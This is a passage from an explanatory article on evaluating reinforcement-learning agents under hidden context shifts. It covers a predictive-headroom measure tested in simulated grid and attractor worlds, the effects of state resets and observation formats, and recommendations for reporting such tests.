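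The first term scores a forecast that uses the true context c. The second scores the best possible forecast from the current state and action alone, which weights each context by how often it occurs with that state and action in the recorded data. E is the average over all recorded steps. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and learning which of two equally likely button wirings applies provides log 2, or about 0.69, nats of information.

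The researchers compared the headroom with two other quantities. The first measures how much the contexts differ at a fixed set of states and actions, with every context weighted by its original probability. The second keeps those weights but uses the states and actions the agent visited. If the second is lower than the first, the agent spent its time where the contexts differ less. If the headroom is lower still, that usually means the visited states reveal the context.

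They calculated all three in simple simulated worlds, using 5,000 episodes of random actions for each setting:

- In Wind, the grid world described earlier, the hidden wind can blow along both axes.
- In Resistance, which uses the same grid, every action fails with a hidden probability of up to 0.9.
- In Attractor, one of four hidden corners pulls a moving point towards it, and the agent sees the point's position and velocity.

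| World | Fixed states and actions | Visited states and actions, original context weights | Predictive headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Resistance | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attractor | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

In Wind, the contexts differ a lot, but the headroom is less than a tenth of the value at fixed states. Walls that block the wind explain part of the drop. The larger part occurs because even a model without memory can estimate the wind from the agent's position.

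The headroom is also low in Resistance, but there it is because the contexts make nearly the same predictions for a single step. Four of the seven actions do nothing in an empty room, so their failures can't be observed. Even for an action that has an effect, knowing the failure rate improves the prediction by only about 0.15 nats. A context encoder would add little in either world. To change that, a designer would have to make the contexts differ more in Resistance and stop the position from revealing the context in Wind, which stronger winds alone would not do.

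### Resetting the state

If evidence about the context builds up in the state, resetting the state should remove it. Smirnov and colleagues tested this by moving the agent to a random position during the episode while keeping the context the same. In Wind, the headroom rose from 0.078 without resets to 0.411 with a reset every ten steps and 0.723 with one every two.

In Attractor, resetting the position every ten steps raised the headroom only from 0.112 to 0.143. Also resetting the velocity to zero raised it to 0.473. The point had been accelerating towards the hidden corner, so its velocity still revealed the direction of the pull. Randomising the starting position may therefore leave much of the evidence about a hidden parameter in place.

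The resets also changed which states the agent visited. With resets every two steps, the headroom in Wind exceeded 0.620, the value for the states visited without resets, probably because the agent spent less time against the walls. The increase in headroom therefore overstates how much information the position had carried.

### Limits of the measure

These results come from synthetic worlds with known transition probabilities and random actions. Smirnov and colleagues did not train policies or compare returns, so they did not show that any published benchmark has low headroom. A trained policy visits different states, so the headroom has to be measured again on the data that policy collects.

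The button game shows how large the difference can be. If the agent presses buttons at random, it is as likely to drift left as right with either wiring, so its visible position gives no information about the wiring and the headroom is the full 0.69 nats. Under the memoryless policy described above, one episode with each wiring takes 20 steps in total, and the agent is at zero in only 6 of them. In the other 14, its position identifies the wiring. Five of the six steps at zero occur with reversed buttons, so even there the wiring is partly predictable, and the headroom falls to about 0.14 nats.

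Memory nevertheless raises the average return from 7.5 to 9.5, because an agent without it repeats the same mistake each time it comes back to zero. Memory can therefore help even when headroom is low, since headroom concerns the average prediction one step ahead, and a few wrong actions can lose a large part of the return. Smirnov and colleagues add that a context encoder may also help a network learn, even if the current state already contains the information.

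Uneven episode lengths can also distort the measure. If a helpful wind carries the agent to the goal sooner, those episodes have fewer steps, so that wind makes up less of the recorded data. The headroom can then fall even if the state contains no information about the wind. All episodes in Attractor had the same length, which avoids this problem.

### The format of the observations

The choice of observations can also make a test harder than the change in context alone would. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, studied world models for agents that keep learning as conditions change. They varied the surroundings and the observation format separately to see what stops such an agent from reusing what it knows when the rules stay the same.

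They trained two kinds of world model, Dyna-Q and TD-MPC, in one room of a grid world, with six training runs for each format. They then froze the models and measured their next-step prediction errors in other rooms. By "physical context" they mean a room's location and layout, not mass or friction. The agent turned and moved by the same rules everywhere, so this tests whether the models can reuse learned dynamics in a new room, not whether they can handle new dynamics.

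In one format, the model received the agent's coordinates and direction. In another, it received the direction and the distance to the nearest obstacle on each side, and a third format combined the two. In new rooms, errors rose with the coordinate format, especially where the coordinates were far outside the training range, but stayed much more stable with the distance format. Errors with the combined format fell in between, although it contained everything that the distance format did.

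In the clearest comparison, Mesbah and Wu kept the layout and moved the whole room by 26 or 39 cells. This changed nothing relevant to the next step, but the models that received coordinates still made larger errors. When they instead moved the obstacles within the original room, some error was unavoidable because coordinates do not show the obstacles' new positions.

The distance format is an optimistic case because it removes the kind of change that the test introduces. The study also measured prediction errors rather than returns, but it shows that a model can fail in a new context because its inputs are unfamiliar, even when the rules it learned still apply. The same coordinates can be useful in Wind, where they contain evidence about the hidden context. Two methods are therefore comparable only if they receive the same observations.

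### What a convincing test reports

Readers need to see the training and test contexts side by side. For a simulated humanoid, Chen and colleagues list training friction from 0.2 to 1.1 and test friction of 0.1; training masses from 0.7 to 1.3 times normal and a test mass of 1.5 times normal; and training delays of up to 60 milliseconds and a test delay of 80. All three test values are modestly outside the training range. Results outside that range should have their own column, because a single average over all contexts can hide a collapse in performance there.

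Tests should also change several quantities together. When Chen and colleagues combined changes in physics with delays and other disturbances, their strongest online and offline methods both fell below half of their normal scores, a larger drop than any single disturbance caused.

Comparing a memoryless policy trained on the same contexts with a policy that receives the true context shows whether the test requires context inference. If both do equally well inside the training range, inferring the context has little benefit there, and an encoder's good score is weak evidence that it has inferred the context. A large difference between them means that inference could help. Outside the training range, the policy that receives the true context can also fail, so specialist policies trained for a few test contexts are a better reference. Predictive headroom, measured on the trained policy's own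 data, can help explain a small difference between the two baselines.

Tests should report a worst-case score alongside the average return, and sometimes a separate measure of safety. In a test where a robot arm opened a drawer under unfamiliar conditions, Chen and colleagues found that domain randomisation matched the 99.6% success rate of SPiDR, a method that also penalises unsafe outcomes. But the domain-randomised policy exceeded the joint-strain limit in every episode, while SPiDR stayed within it in 84% of episodes.

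Training with several random seeds shows how much a score depends on chance. In one of CARL's pendulum tests, the agent never learned the task in some of the 20 training runs, which made the average very uncertain. Each seed should be a separate training run, because repeated episodes with one policy do not show how another training run would turn out.

Researchers should disclose any choice they made by looking at test results, including the settings, the training schedule and which version of the policy to keep. Mráz and Biedenkapp, for example, chose their best schedule this way. Making such choices on a third set of contexts, separate from the training and test contexts, keeps them from inflating the test score. If the test is meant to measure extrapolation, this third set should also lie outside the training range, without overlapping the test contexts.
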